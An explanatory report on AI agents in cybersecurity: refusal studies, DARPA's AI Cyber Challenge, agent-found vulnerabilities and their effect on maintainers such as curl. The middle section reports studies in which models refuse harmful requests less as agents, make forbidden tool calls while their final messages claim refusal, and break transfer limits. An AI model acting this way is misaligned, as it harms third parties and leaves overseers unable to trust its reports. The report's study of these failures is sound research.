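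Yuan and colleagues tested safe completions on 620 prompts related to biological risk. In the controlled comparison, the new training kept safety at the same level and raised helpfulness by about half a point on a four-point scale. The released models differed more. Of the answers that graders marked as unsafe, 42.7% of o3's carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. So a smaller share of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers contained detail that would help someone working in a lab.

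OpenAI's plans for Astra rely on the same physical obstacle. The company is less worried about a single biological answer getting past one layer of defence, because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored troubleshooting, and each further question gives the safeguards another chance to stop the attacker. An agent writing an exploit also needs a lot of troubleshooting, but it does this itself, so the user may ask only once.

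This difference between software and biology could shrink. OpenAI lists laboratory automation among the bottlenecks it is studying as it prepares for more dangerous biological capabilities. If an agent could order experiments from an automated laboratory and read the results, it could test and revise its work as an agent with a debugger does. For now, the argument that a limit on detail doesn't work for actions applies most strongly to software and much less to fields where people have to handle materials.

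### Doing harm and helping someone else do it

Both kinds of safeguard involve a judgement about responsibility. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values Anthropic wants its models to have, treats harm that Claude causes directly as generally worse than harm that comes about through another person's free choice. It considers a locksmith who breaks into a house more to blame than one who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar, though both may have done wrong. It also holds Claude to a higher standard for what Claude does unasked than for what it does on instruction.

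A chatbot that explains a software flaw may facilitate harm, but someone else has to carry it out. An agent that uses the flaw to attack a stranger's server is much closer to causing harm directly, even though somebody told it to attack. Giving a model tools can therefore move it from facilitating harm to causing it directly, even when the request concerns the same flaw.

When an agent builds an exploit and hands over the file, it is harder to say whether the harm is direct or facilitated. The agent has not broken into anything, and another person must still decide to use the exploit. But that person only has to run the file, whereas a student in a lockpicking class must learn and practise before burgling anyone. Leaving the decision to someone else reduces the agent's share of the blame but does very little to reduce the danger. A developer that gave great weight to direct harm and little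 to facilitated harm could end up with an agent that refuses to attack a server but builds an exploit for someone else to use.

OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex card draws the line differently. It counts assistance that *enables* unauthorised or destructive acts on other people's systems as a harmful action, so the category covers both providing a finished attack and carrying it out. For Astra, OpenAI also treats harmful acts that the model takes without an authorised request as a separate risk alongside deliberate misuse, which is close to Anthropic's distinction between instructed and uninstructed behaviour.

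### The same request as a question and as a task

Even a model trained to recognise harmful requests might apply that training less reliably when it has tools. The clearest test is to give the same model the same request twice, once as a question to answer and once as a task to carry out.

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, come closest to this. They gave eight open-weight models harmful requests from AgentHarm, a public benchmark for agents, under several conditions. In one, the model had no tools and answered in ordinary text. In another, it could see the relevant tools but was told to reply in prose. In the last, it was told to carry out the request. The table shows the share of harmful requests each model refused.

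| Model | No tools | Tools visible, told to reply in prose | Told to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 39.5% | 9.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.2% | 64.2% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 97.1% | 74.4% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 96.8% | 73.0% | 29.5% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 72.5% | 53.5% | 45.4% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5% | 85.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5% | 79.1% | 67.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 82.6% | 79.4% |

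All eight models refused less often when they could act than in chat, and their chat results were a poor predictor of the size of the drop. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 12B refused almost equally often in chat, but as agents one refused about a tenth of the requests and the other more than three quarters. Encouraging the models to use tools without providing any made little difference, whereas much of the drop occurred as soon as they could see the tools.

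Rodríguez and colleagues scored the two kinds of task differently. A language model judged the chat answers, while the tool tasks were scored by whether the tested model called the relevant functions. The wording around each request also differed, and the researchers accept that such differences may explain part of the gap. They also switched off the models' extended reasoning where they could, so the figures may not apply to systems that reason at length before acting. The drop of 84 percentage points in one model is too large to dismiss for these reasons, but the drop of 15 or 16 points in Gemma 4 12B is less certain.

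*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) provides weaker evidence than its headline figure suggests. The experiment put two open-weight models in a simulated bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer and gave them the same prompts with and without tools. With tools, Llama 3.1 broke or tried to break the rules in up to 85% of cases, depending on the type of request. Without tools, a forbidden transfer was impossible by design, so a rise from zero was close to guaranteed. It is fairer to compare the models' actions with what they wrote. Llama 3.1 never proposed breaking the rules in text, which suggests a real gap between its text and its actions. But Mistral 7B proposed breaking them in 18% of the cases that presented the transfer as an emergency, the same rate at which it broke them with tools. Most of the requests were ordinary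 banking tasks, so the experiment tests rule-following more than refusal to cause harm.

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six leading models from several companies access to mock databases and counted the runs in which a model made a forbidden tool call and then refused in its final message. Even when the instructions stressed safety, this happened in 219 of roughly 4,500 runs. When the instructions encouraged tool use, 211 of GPT-5.2's 266 written refusals (79%) came with a forbidden call, compared with 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

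Some of these contradictions are less alarming than they sound, because a model may open a file, realise it contains private records and then decline to pass them on. Cartagena and Teixeira cannot always distinguish this from a model saying it refuses to do something it has already done. Claude's good overall record came largely from not using the tools, which was the case in 74% of its runs under neutral instructions. When the models did use tools, each of the six avoided forbidden calls in only 11% to 24% of runs. The study still gives a clear reason not to judge an agent by its last message. A separate program that blocked forbidden calls reduced leaks of personal data in all six models, but the models kept attempting the calls at about the same rate.

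A tool call does not always mean that a model has complied with a harmful request, either. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) tests whether models fetch a web page when a request is harmful, and notes that a call can be appropriate if the task is to classify or moderate the material. It leaves tools that run code to future work.

None of these four experiments gave a model a real program and a command line and compared how willing it was to explain an exploit with how willing it was to build one. The general finding that models refuse less as agents is fairly well supported for small and medium-sized open-weight models, but no sound public comparison has yet tested it for exploit-writing by the strongest current models.

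## What did DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge show?

In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, seven AI systems spent about 143 hours looking for flaws in real open-source programs, proving the flaws existed and writing patches. No human help was allowed. The US defence research agency DARPA ran the two-year contest with its health counterpart, ARPA-H. The organisers had planted most of the flaws, so they could count how many of those the systems missed, which nobody can do with ordinary software.

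### The forerunner without language models

DARPA had held a similar contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge, from 2014 to 2016. *ATLANTIS* (2025), a technical report on the system that won the AI Cyber Challenge, describes the earlier entrants as fully autonomous systems that detected, exploited and patched flaws. They relied on fuzzing and symbolic execution rather than language models. Symbolic execution treats a program's input as an unknown and works out which values lead down a given path. The targets were simplified programs on an artificial platform with only seven system calls, the requests a program makes to its operating system.

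The AI Cyber Challenge used real software instead, and it gave no points for exploitation. The organisers first hoped to cover many programming languages. According to a recap by lkmidas (2025), they narrowed the scope to C, Java and the Linux kernel for the semifinal in August 2024, then dropped the kernel for the final. Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final.

### What earned points

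The organisers copied well-known projects, such as the download tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark, and inserted new flaws into the copies. DARPA's programme manager, Andrew Carney, said that no person had seen these flaws before and no language model had been trained on them, so a model could not find them by reproducing its training data.

The fullest account of the rules and results is Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC)*. They had access to the contest database and the code of all seven systems. Some of them had also competed, mostly for the winning team. They describe 48 scored challenges. In 16, a system had to search a whole program, and in the other 32 it received a recent change to the code and had to check whether the change had introduced a flaw. A system could submit four kinds of work:

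| Submission | What the system had to deliver | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability | An input that makes the program crash or misbehave | 1 to 2 |
| Patch | A change that removes the flaw and keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
| Assessment | A verdict on whether a static analyser's warning is correct | 0.5 to 1 |
| Bundle | Links between the proof, patch and warning for the same flaw | −7 to 7 |

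The organisers ran the proofs, then rebuilt each patched program and tested it against every team's proofs. A system got no credit for describing a flaw, however well. Only the assessments dealt with a written report, and they only required the system to give the right verdict.

Most points shrank with time, so a last-minute submission earned half as much as an immediate one. The organisers also multiplied each team's points on a challenge by an accuracy factor:

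accuracy factor = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

Here *r* is the share of the team's submissions that were correct. A team that was right 90% of the time lost almost nothing, and one that was right half the time lost about 6%. The organisers kept the penalty small to leave room for experimental methods. It would be lenient for a volunteer maintainer, who has to read the incorrect submissions too.

### What the systems found and fixed

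DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems together found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They analysed 54 million lines of code and took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch.

The systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, but two sets of percentages have been published. Carney's award slides, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, gave the total as 70, so 77% were found and 61% patched. DARPA later corrected the total to 63, which raised the figures to 86% and 68%. Its page describes the 68% as a share of the vulnerabilities identified, but it is a share of all 63 planted flaws. The 43 patched were 80% of the 54 found.

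These totals combine the results of seven systems. The best system, from Team Atlanta, had 43 proofs and 31 patches accepted. The runner-up, from the security company Trail of Bits (2025), found 28 vulnerabilities and patched 19.

In the semifinal a year earlier, the competing systems had found 22 of 59 planted flaws and patched 15, taking two hours per patch on average. The improvement is large, but the two rounds are hard to compare because the final left out the kernel and had different budgets. The semifinal also gave credit for a patch only if the same system had produced a proof of the flaw.

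The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, six in C programs and 12 in Java programs, and 11 patches, all for Java. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, with 12 patched. Woeste gives 27 in *Hack to the Future*. Woeste works for OSTIF, the non-profit that coordinated reports to the affected projects. The counts probably differ because people were still checking the flaws when DARPA announced its results.

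### What a success cost

It cost $359,000 to run the seven systems in the final, including $82,000 for language models. Carney's slides give a cost of about $152 per "task success", which could be a proof, a patch, an assessment or a bundle. Dividing the total by $152 gives about 2,360 successes.

Without duplicates, the submission figures in Zhang and colleagues' analysis add up to only about 590, of which about 430 were correct. Duplicates probably explain most of the gap, since one team's system submitted more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. By this count, a distinct correct submission cost a little over $800.

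Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws* reported that finding and patching a vulnerability cost $152 on average. That figure is too low, because a flaw that a system found, patched and bundled counted as several successes. Trail of Bits spent $39,600 in the final and produced 19 correct patches, or roughly $2,100 for each flaw it fixed. That is still cheap compared with many security audits and with the larger bug bounties (rewards companies pay to outsiders who report flaws), which DARPA says can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars.

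These figures exclude development, the organisers' work and the labour of the people who later checked the real flaws. Each finalist received $2 million to improve its system in the year before the final, for a total of $14 million, or about 39 times the cost of the final run. A company that reuses a finished system doesn't have to pay for its development again, so the running cost is the better guide to what the next flaw would cost, though a poor guide to the cost of building such a system.

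### Three ways to divide the work

All seven teams combined language models with fuzzers and other conventional tools. They disagreed about how much to leave to the models.

**Team Atlanta**, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, built Atlantis as a set of largely separate systems. One handled C, one handled Java and a third handled both. The team made them different on purpose, so that if one broke down, the others would carry on. The C system altered the target program heavily when compiling it, which gave its fuzzers better information but could go wrong. The third system did not alter the compilation and used language models more. Atlantis also had several agents of different designs work on repairing each flaw, and it took the first patch that passed its checks. It never submitted a patch without a proof.

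Trail of Bits designed Buttercup as a fixed sequence of small tasks and used a language model only where older tools fell short. Models wrote test inputs for two standard fuzzers. To patch a flaw, one agent looked for the cause, a second chose how to fix it, a third wrote the code and a fourth studied any failure. The team avoided the most expensive reasoning models because it expected mid-priced models to be good enough for such small tasks.

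Theori, a company with researchers in the United States and South Korea, gave the models the most freedom. In its system, **RoboDuck**, a static analyser and models reading the code first listed suspected bugs. RoboDuck ranked the bugs by a model's confidence in each, and agents then tried to prove and patch the most likely ones. If the agents had found no proof after at least 45 minutes, RoboDuck could submit a patch anyway.

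According to Team Atlanta, Theori got three correct patches this way. These patches are some of the best evidence from the contest that a model can repair a flaw just by reading the code. But fewer than a third of Theori's patches were correct, which Team Atlanta presents as a consequence of working without proofs. Zhang and colleagues trace most of the bad patches to bursts of submissions on one or two challenges, probably because RoboDuck generated many patches in parallel and did too little to remove duplicates. If they are right, Theori's low accuracy came mainly from how it managed its submissions.

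### What decided the scores

| Team | Score | Correct patches | Spent on models | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 31 of 37 | $29,400 | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 19 of 24 | $21,100 | $39,600 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 20 of 63 | $11,500 | $31,800 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 14 of 60 | $12,200 | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 11 of 11 | $2,900 | $57,800 |
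| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 3 of 4 | $1,100 | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 of 3 | $600 | $7,800 |

Teams that ranked higher generally spent more on models, but Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between teams to whether their systems kept running, rather than to how much AI they used. Systems that crashed also stopped running up model costs, so low spending was partly a result of failure.

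Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on and then stopped scoring, probably because of Wireshark, whose compiled test programs took up about a terabyte of disk space. Lacrosse's main computer ran out of memory and never recovered. The team 42-b3yond-6ug scored more points for proofs than either Trail of Bits or Theori, but lost most of its patch points to a bug in how it submitted patches. Even Atlantis failed silently on every challenge from one Java project. Before the final, its code was also set to skip any file with "fuzz" in the path, to avoid patching test code. Hours before the deadline, the team noticed that the organisers had been putting "ossfuzz" in the names of whole projects, which the code would have skipped.

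Accuracy mattered less, though it decided second place. Theori had more points than Trail of Bits before the accuracy penalty but finished 8.7 points behind.

Because breakdowns hid so much of what the systems could do, Zhang and colleagues tested the difficulty of the challenges separately. They ran ordinary fuzzers, with no language model, on every planted flaw that had a suitable test program, and found 34 of the 63. They then gave two simple coding agents a working proof for each flaw. One of them, Anthropic's Claude Code, correctly patched 33. A system that used only these methods and ran reliably throughout the final would have finished in the top three. The comparison somewhat favors the simple methods, since each ran alone in a laboratory and did not have to handle dozens of challenges at once.

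Language models enabled at least one finalist to find each of 22 flaws that the fuzzers missed. Fourteen of these were in Java programs, where fuzzing alone found only four of 23 flaws. To reach the flaw, an input typically had to follow a complicated file format or pass intact through a step such as decompression. A model could read the code and construct such an input. Fifteen of the 22 flaws were in challenges that showed the system a recent code change, which narrowed the search.

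Some failures had little to do with the systems' intelligence. One flaw in systemd, the program that starts most Linux computers, caused a crash only on the second run. The organisers repeated each test 100 times, but systems that tried a proof only once discarded valid proofs. All the systems failed on some other flaws, including two in curl that an input could reach only through several steps of encryption or similar scrambling.

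Patches remained the weak point. Experts read the simple agents' patches that had passed every automatic check and judged 38% of Claude Code's and 46% of the other agent's to be wrong. Some put an arbitrary limit on an endless loop instead of fixing the cause, and one patch to an image library produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits did better, with 16% and 21% of their patches wrong. The models date from 2025 and newer ones make fewer mistakes, but a maintainer who accepted patches with error rates this high without reading them would regularly add errors to the program.

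### After the contest

DARPA set aside another $1.4 million for finalists that used their systems on important software. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, reports that by March 2026 the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and SQLite. DARPA paid out $830,000. These discoveries are better evidence of practical value than the planted flaws, but they don't show how many flaws the systems missed or how much their makers helped.

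The teams had to change the systems first, because the contest used a program to score the output, whereas a maintainer needs a report in plain language. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *OSS-CRS* that the seven published systems were largely unusable outside the teams that built them, because most depended on a cloud set-up that had been shut down. Atlantis also needed more than 20 virtual machines. A few teams had released versions that run on a single computer, and Trail of Bits says that Buttercup works on a laptop. Chin and colleagues moved Atlantis, which several of them had worked on, to a simpler common platform and found ten new bugs, three of them serious, in eight projects.

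Maintainers had reason to be wary of bug reports. Chin and colleagues write that curl closed its bug bounty after a flood of unconfirmed AI-written reports, and that FFmpeg's maintainers complained about Google sending them valid bugs without patches. OSTIF therefore had a security firm, Ada Logics, reproduce every real flaw from the final before anyone contacted a project.

Even so, some of the 27 turned out not to matter. The maintainers of Apache POI, a library that reads Microsoft Office files, tell users to expect any kind of error when it processes a document, and so don't treat an unexpected error as a security flaw. Other projects had already fixed the problem by the time the report was ready. Woeste thinks that was because they had received the contest's test programs earlier and found the same bugs with their own fuzzing.

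Maintainers have confirmed most of the later finds. Of 62 vulnerabilities that the Fuzzing Brain team's system found in 26 projects, maintainers had confirmed 43 and patched 36 when Woeste wrote. Team Atlanta had reported 25, of which nine were fixed and eight more confirmed. The rest may be wrong or unread. Checking reports before sending them has since become more common. In *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, Wolf and Cochran (2026) describe a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft that narrowed thousands of raw AI findings to 99 reports, sent privately to six projects.

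Companies that run critical infrastructure have been slower to take an interest. Theori had signed agreements with fewer than five of them. Tyler Nighswander, a researcher at Theori, blamed red tape and a reluctance to try new technology.

### What the contest says about attack

An attacker also has to find a flaw and prove it, so half of what the contest measured applies directly to attack. The models were general-purpose ones, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, that the public could use at the time. With tools, they helped produce working proofs for most of the planted flaws. But their developers supported the contest with credits and technical help, so it doesn't show whether they would have refused to help a stranger.

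How well the result carries over to real targets depends first on how realistic the planted flaws were. In *AIxCC curl details* (2025), Daniel Stenberg, who founded and leads the curl project, examined the flaws planted in curl. The organisers had added an invented protocol called "totallyfineprotocl" containing a crude error, and used nearly the same trick twice more. Stenberg found the flaws "rather straight forward" and suspected that many current tools would catch them. That judgement rests on one project and on incomplete code, and every finalist failed on two of curl's six planted flaws. But the fuzzing results of Zhang and colleagues also suggest that about half of the challenges were fairly easy.

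The systems also had help that an attacker might lack. They had the source code, and each scored challenge came with a *harness*, a small program that feeds input straight to the code under test. As with the direct call to `reply` in the toy server, a crash found this way may be one that no outsider could cause, because an attacker has to find a route through the finished product.

The contest also gave no credit for exploiting a flaw beyond making the program crash. Six of the planted flaws in PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, made the program hang or run out of memory. An attacker could use these to knock a service offline but not to take over the machine. A team earned no more for a flaw that would let an intruder in. The contest therefore offers almost no evidence about how well the systems could build exploits. Its 2016 forerunner did score exploitation, but only on artificial programs.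 Evidence about attacks must come from other tests, such as the simulated networks of the UK's AI Security Institute. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra models have now beaten the hardest of these networks.

In some ways the rules made the work harder than an attacker's. Finalists lost points for wrong submissions and had to write patches, while an attacker can discard false leads and ignore patches. An attacker can also restart their own system if it crashes, and Trail of Bits and Theori would have scored many more points if the rules had let them do the same. An attacker may also need only one flaw, in which case missing nine out of 63 hardly matters.

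DARPA required the finalists to publish their code, so attackers can use the systems too. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could adapt the designs to generate exploits, but argue that defenders benefit more because the systems also repair the flaws they find. That argument holds only if the repairs reach users before attackers do. It also assumes that defenders will run the systems, and by Nighswander's account many of the companies with the most to protect have not started.

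## How well do agents find flaws in real software?

Outside a contest like DARPA's, nobody has a list of planted flaws to compare an agent's results with. If an agent searches a web browser and reports twenty flaws, its developer can find out how many of the twenty are real, but not how many the agent missed.

### Two ways to be wrong

An agent can report a flaw that isn't there, or it can miss one that is. *Precision* is the share of its reports that prove true, and *recall* is the share of all the flaws in the program that it finds:

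precision = true reports ÷ all reports

recall = true reports ÷ all flaws in the program

Suppose a program has 60 flaws and an agent submits 20 reports, each about a different flaw, and 15 are correct. Its precision is 75% (15 of 20) and its recall is 25% (15 of 60). Nobody knows how many flaws real software has, so nobody can calculate recall. Lbath and colleagues therefore rate systems by precision, which only requires checking each report. This favours cautious agents. An agent that reported only the flaw it was surest of could have 100% precision and miss the other 59.

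Precision also depends on who decides what counts as a flaw. A security firm may accept any bug it can reproduce, while the program's maintainers may call the same bug harmless.

### From guided to unattended searches

By late 2024 agents could plan a whole search instead of performing single steps, as Google's Big Sleep did to find the SQLite flaw described earlier. In 2025 Big Sleep found another SQLite flaw that attackers already knew about and were about to use. Joyce (2025) reports in *Our Big Sleep agent makes a big leap, and other AI news* that Google combined the agent's search with intelligence about the attackers and reported the flaw in time for a repair. Joyce, a Google vice president, believes this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attack of this kind. The post does not describe the intelligence, so it is hard to tell how much it narrowed the agent's search.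 By October 2026, maintainers had fixed 82 of the 87 flaws on Big Sleep's public list.

By May 2025, maintainers had confirmed or fixed 94% of the bugs reported by RepoAudit, an agent that examines whole code repositories. Lbath and colleagues rate it A3, just short of working unattended.

They date unattended discovery (A4) to about June 2025, citing an agent from the security company XBOW. The agent attacks running websites and topped the US leaderboard of HackerOne, a platform where companies invite outsiders to report flaws. XBOW's founder told CyberScoop that a person gives the agent a web address and perhaps some login details, and the agent does the rest. NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* explains that conventional software with fixed rules checks the agent's findings, because the researcher behind the agent does not trust language models to verify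 vulnerabilities.

XBOW submitted nearly 1,060 reports. The companies that received them had reached a verdict on 886:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 130 |
| Accepted, mostly without a fix | 303 |
| Duplicate of an earlier report | 208 |
| Informative, but needing no action | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |

Lbath and colleagues count 72% of the reports as genuine, the sum of the first three rows. A duplicate may well describe a real flaw, but the company already knew about it. Without the duplicates, the share of useful reports is 49%. XBOW's staff reviewed every report before sending it, to comply with HackerOne's policy on automated tools, so both percentages measure the agent and its reviewers together.

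### Old flaws in well-searched code

These results did not show whether an agent could find much in code that specialists had already searched for years. Carlini and colleagues tested this with Claude Mythos Preview, using the simple scaffold described earlier. Each agent finished by either reporting that it had found no bug or writing a report with steps to reproduce one. In almost every case, nobody intervened after the first prompt.

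The oldest flaw they found had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security, for 27 years. When data goes missing during a transfer, the receiving computer tells the sender which stretches have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. The model found that OpenBSD checked where an acknowledged stretch ended but not where it began. That mistake is usually harmless. It causes a crash only if the starting number appears to be both below the gap and above everything acknowledged so far. Both conditions can appear to hold because these numbers eventually wrap round to zero and OpenBSD compared them by subtraction, which gives the wrong sign when two numbers are far enough apart. OpenBSD then deleted the only gap on its list, tried to attach a new one to the deleted entry, and crashed. An outsider could do this to any OpenBSD machine that answered network connections.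 OpenBSD has since fixed the flaw.

The 16-year-old FFmpeg flaw also came from combining choices that look reasonable separately. FFmpeg marks unused positions in its table with the number 65,535. In a frame with 65,536 slices, numbered from zero, the last slice has that number too, so the program mistakes an unused position for part of the slice. The marker dates from 2003, and it became a vulnerability when somebody reorganised the code in 2010.

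Anthropic ran the scaffold about a thousand times on OpenBSD for less than $20,000, which produced the 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be. Searching FFmpeg took several hundred runs and cost about $10,000. These figures don't include the cost of having people check the results.

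Finding an old flaw is impressive only if people had already been looking for flaws in that program, as they had in these two. Anthropic also compared models on about 1,000 open-source projects, with one run from each of roughly 7,000 starting points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each produced about 250 to 275 crashes of the two mildest kinds, and Mythos Preview produced 595.

### Who checked the findings

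A few striking flaws cannot show how often a model is right. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the programme that gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, supplies figures from a scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Reported by the model | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Assessed by people | 1,752 |
| Judged valid | 1,587 (90.6% of those assessed) |
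| Judged valid and high or critical | 1,094 (62.4% of those assessed) |

Six outside security firms assessed most of the findings, and Anthropic assessed a small share itself. The assessors reproduced each problem and rated its severity again. Lbath and colleagues count this as independent confirmation, and it is much better evidence than a developer's own verdict. But Anthropic engaged the firms, supplied the findings and put the most severe ones first. Nothing indicates that the 1,752 assessed findings were a random sample, so the 90.6% is weak evidence about the nearly 17,000 findings that the model rated medium or low.

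By 2 November the firms had reviewed 6,376 findings from all of Anthropic's models and judged 94.2% valid, according to Anthropic's (2026) dashboard. Another 31,590 were still waiting for review or had gone to maintainers without it. A finding counts as valid even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it. Anthropic acknowledges that the firms can make mistakes and considers the number of patches a more reliable measure, though slow. Maintainers had patched 629 findings by 2 November.

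Outsiders can check only part of this. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in June that Anthropic was withholding details and asking people to trust it. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he found "something fishy" in how few of the flaws had patches. Some of the secrecy is justified, because publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. As a compromise, Anthropic publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report. When it later releases the details, anyone can check that they match the fingerprint.

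Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, reviewed these records about five months after the programme began. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Garrity reported 202 fixed findings and 245 withdrawn ones, and doubted the 91.4% true-positive rate that Anthropic gave at the time. The withdrawals are weak evidence of false alarms, because an entry can also count as withdrawn when somebody edits its details or when it repeats a known issue (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026). Garrity's stronger criticism was that Anthropic's dashboard gave a total of 421 patched findings while its detailed list showed 202. Anthropic later lowered some of its other totals after discovering that many of its reported findings were duplicates of each other.

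Reviewers have confirmed the model's findings more often than its severity ratings. In April, contractors gave exactly the same rating as the model in 89% of 198 reports. In the larger May review, the model had rated all 1,752 findings high or critical, but the assessors rated fewer than two thirds of them that severe. Garrity found that, among findings maintainers had also rated, the model had rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%.

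### What reached curl

Daniel Stenberg of curl has published the best long record of the security reports that a software project receives. In May 2025, in a post that Willison (2025) reproduced, he wrote that curl had not yet received one valid security report made with AI help. In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) wrote that by July only about 5% of that year's reports had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. He classed about 20% of all submissions as "AI slop", so many of the other bad reports probably came from people who worked without AI or hid their use of it.

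AI tools were finding real flaws in curl before the end of 2025. The researcher Joshua Rogers sent the project a long list of possible problems he had found with AI-assisted tools. In *Daniel Stenberg's note on AI assisted curl bug reports*, Willison quotes Stenberg, who had already made 22 fixes from the list, calling them "truly awesome findings." Most were small bugs. Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week* (13 December 2025) reported that AI tools had found all three vulnerabilities curl was then preparing to announce.

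Ordinary submissions improved in March 2026. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, found that 15% to 16% of them were confirmed vulnerabilities, a slightly higher share than before AI reports became common. He also found many more reports of other real bugs. Almost every report now involved AI. In an informal poll, people from more than 20 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, described the same trend. By October Stenberg considered the bad reports practically gone. The new reports were far too long, but they often included a working way to reproduce the problem.

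Mythos Preview's results on curl were less impressive. In May, someone with access to the model ran it on curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent the team five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The team spent several hours checking them and accepted one, which was of low severity. Three of the others described behaviour that curl's documentation already covered, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, attributes the small result to decades of careful work on curl. Other AI tools had also prompted 200 to 300 fixes over the previous eight to ten months, so the easier flaws were gone. Stenberg saw no sign that the model was much better than those tools and called the excitement about it mainly marketing.

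That verdict is fair, but it covers only one scan of one program. Mozilla's results were very different. By Anthropic's account, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6.

On 5 November 2026, OSS Scanner, a free Anthropic service for open-source projects, sent curl a larger batch of 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the curl team judged 5 to be vulnerabilities, 36 to be ordinary bugs and 3 not to be bugs. The team found the remaining claim so wrong that its proposed patch would have created the flaw it described.

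Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) described a real problem, almost the same share as in Anthropic's May review. Only 11% described what curl's maintainers consider a vulnerability. The two groups of findings differ, because the scanner had rated 44 of the 45 low and curl had recently become stricter about minor flaws. Still, the comparison shows how a developer can report precision above 90% while a maintainer finds most of the claims exaggerated. Other maintainers accept far more. Lbath and colleagues cite wolfSSL, a cryptography library, where 97% were confirmed.

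Curl's records also hint at recall, the share of existing flaws that a scan finds. Stenberg expected about 30 announced vulnerabilities by the middle of 2026, and by November the team had confirmed 81 for the year. Roughly 50 therefore came to light after the Mythos Preview scan, which had found one. New code may have introduced some of them, but if most were already there in May, the scan missed nearly all the flaws present, though more runs might have found more.

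### What precision means for a maintainer's week

In 2025 a report to curl took up three or four people, for between half an hour and three hours each. Suppose three people spend one hour each, so that every report costs three hours of work. The cost of finding one genuine vulnerability among the reports is then:

hours per genuine vulnerability = 3 ÷ precision

The first two rows below use curl's approximate report rates and precision, and the third is hypothetical.

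| Period | Reports per week | Precision | Checking per week | Genuine vulnerabilities per week | Checking per genuine vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 2 | 5% | 6 hours | 0.1 | 60 hours |
| Spring 2026 | 7 | 15% | 21 hours | 1 | 20 hours |
| Same volume, better reports | 7 | 90% | 21 hours | 6 | 3.3 hours |

Between the first two rows, precision triples, so the time spent checking reports for each genuine vulnerability falls by two thirds. But the team spends three and a half times as long on checking overall, because there are more reports. Some of curl's maintainers may have only three hours a week for the project, and checking would take more than that in this example.

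Higher precision also creates work, because someone has to patch each genuine vulnerability, find out when it entered the code and publish an explanation for users. At 90% precision, curl's maintainers would have to do this six times a week. In May 2026 Stenberg was spending almost every day on security reports and considering shorter hours for health reasons. Since 26 October, the project has asked people to report minor vulnerabilities in public, partly so that more volunteers can help. Public reporting also gives attackers slightly longer to exploit them.

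### Patches

An agent that also writes the patch could take over some of this work. By October 2025, Google's CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects. It tests whether each patch removes the cause of the flaw without breaking anything else, and passes on only those that do. Lbath and colleagues say agents could patch flaws unattended from that month, four months after they could find them unattended. They think agents reached expert level around September 2026, largely because of OpenAI's Defense Factory, a system that repairs software for partner organisations. Its users rolled back only 0.53% of the fixes.

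Neither number shows how often the patches were correct. The 72 fixes are the successes, with no count of the patches that failed. A rollback rate includes failures, but only those somebody notices. Software with an incomplete patch usually keeps working, so its owner may see no reason to undo the patch.

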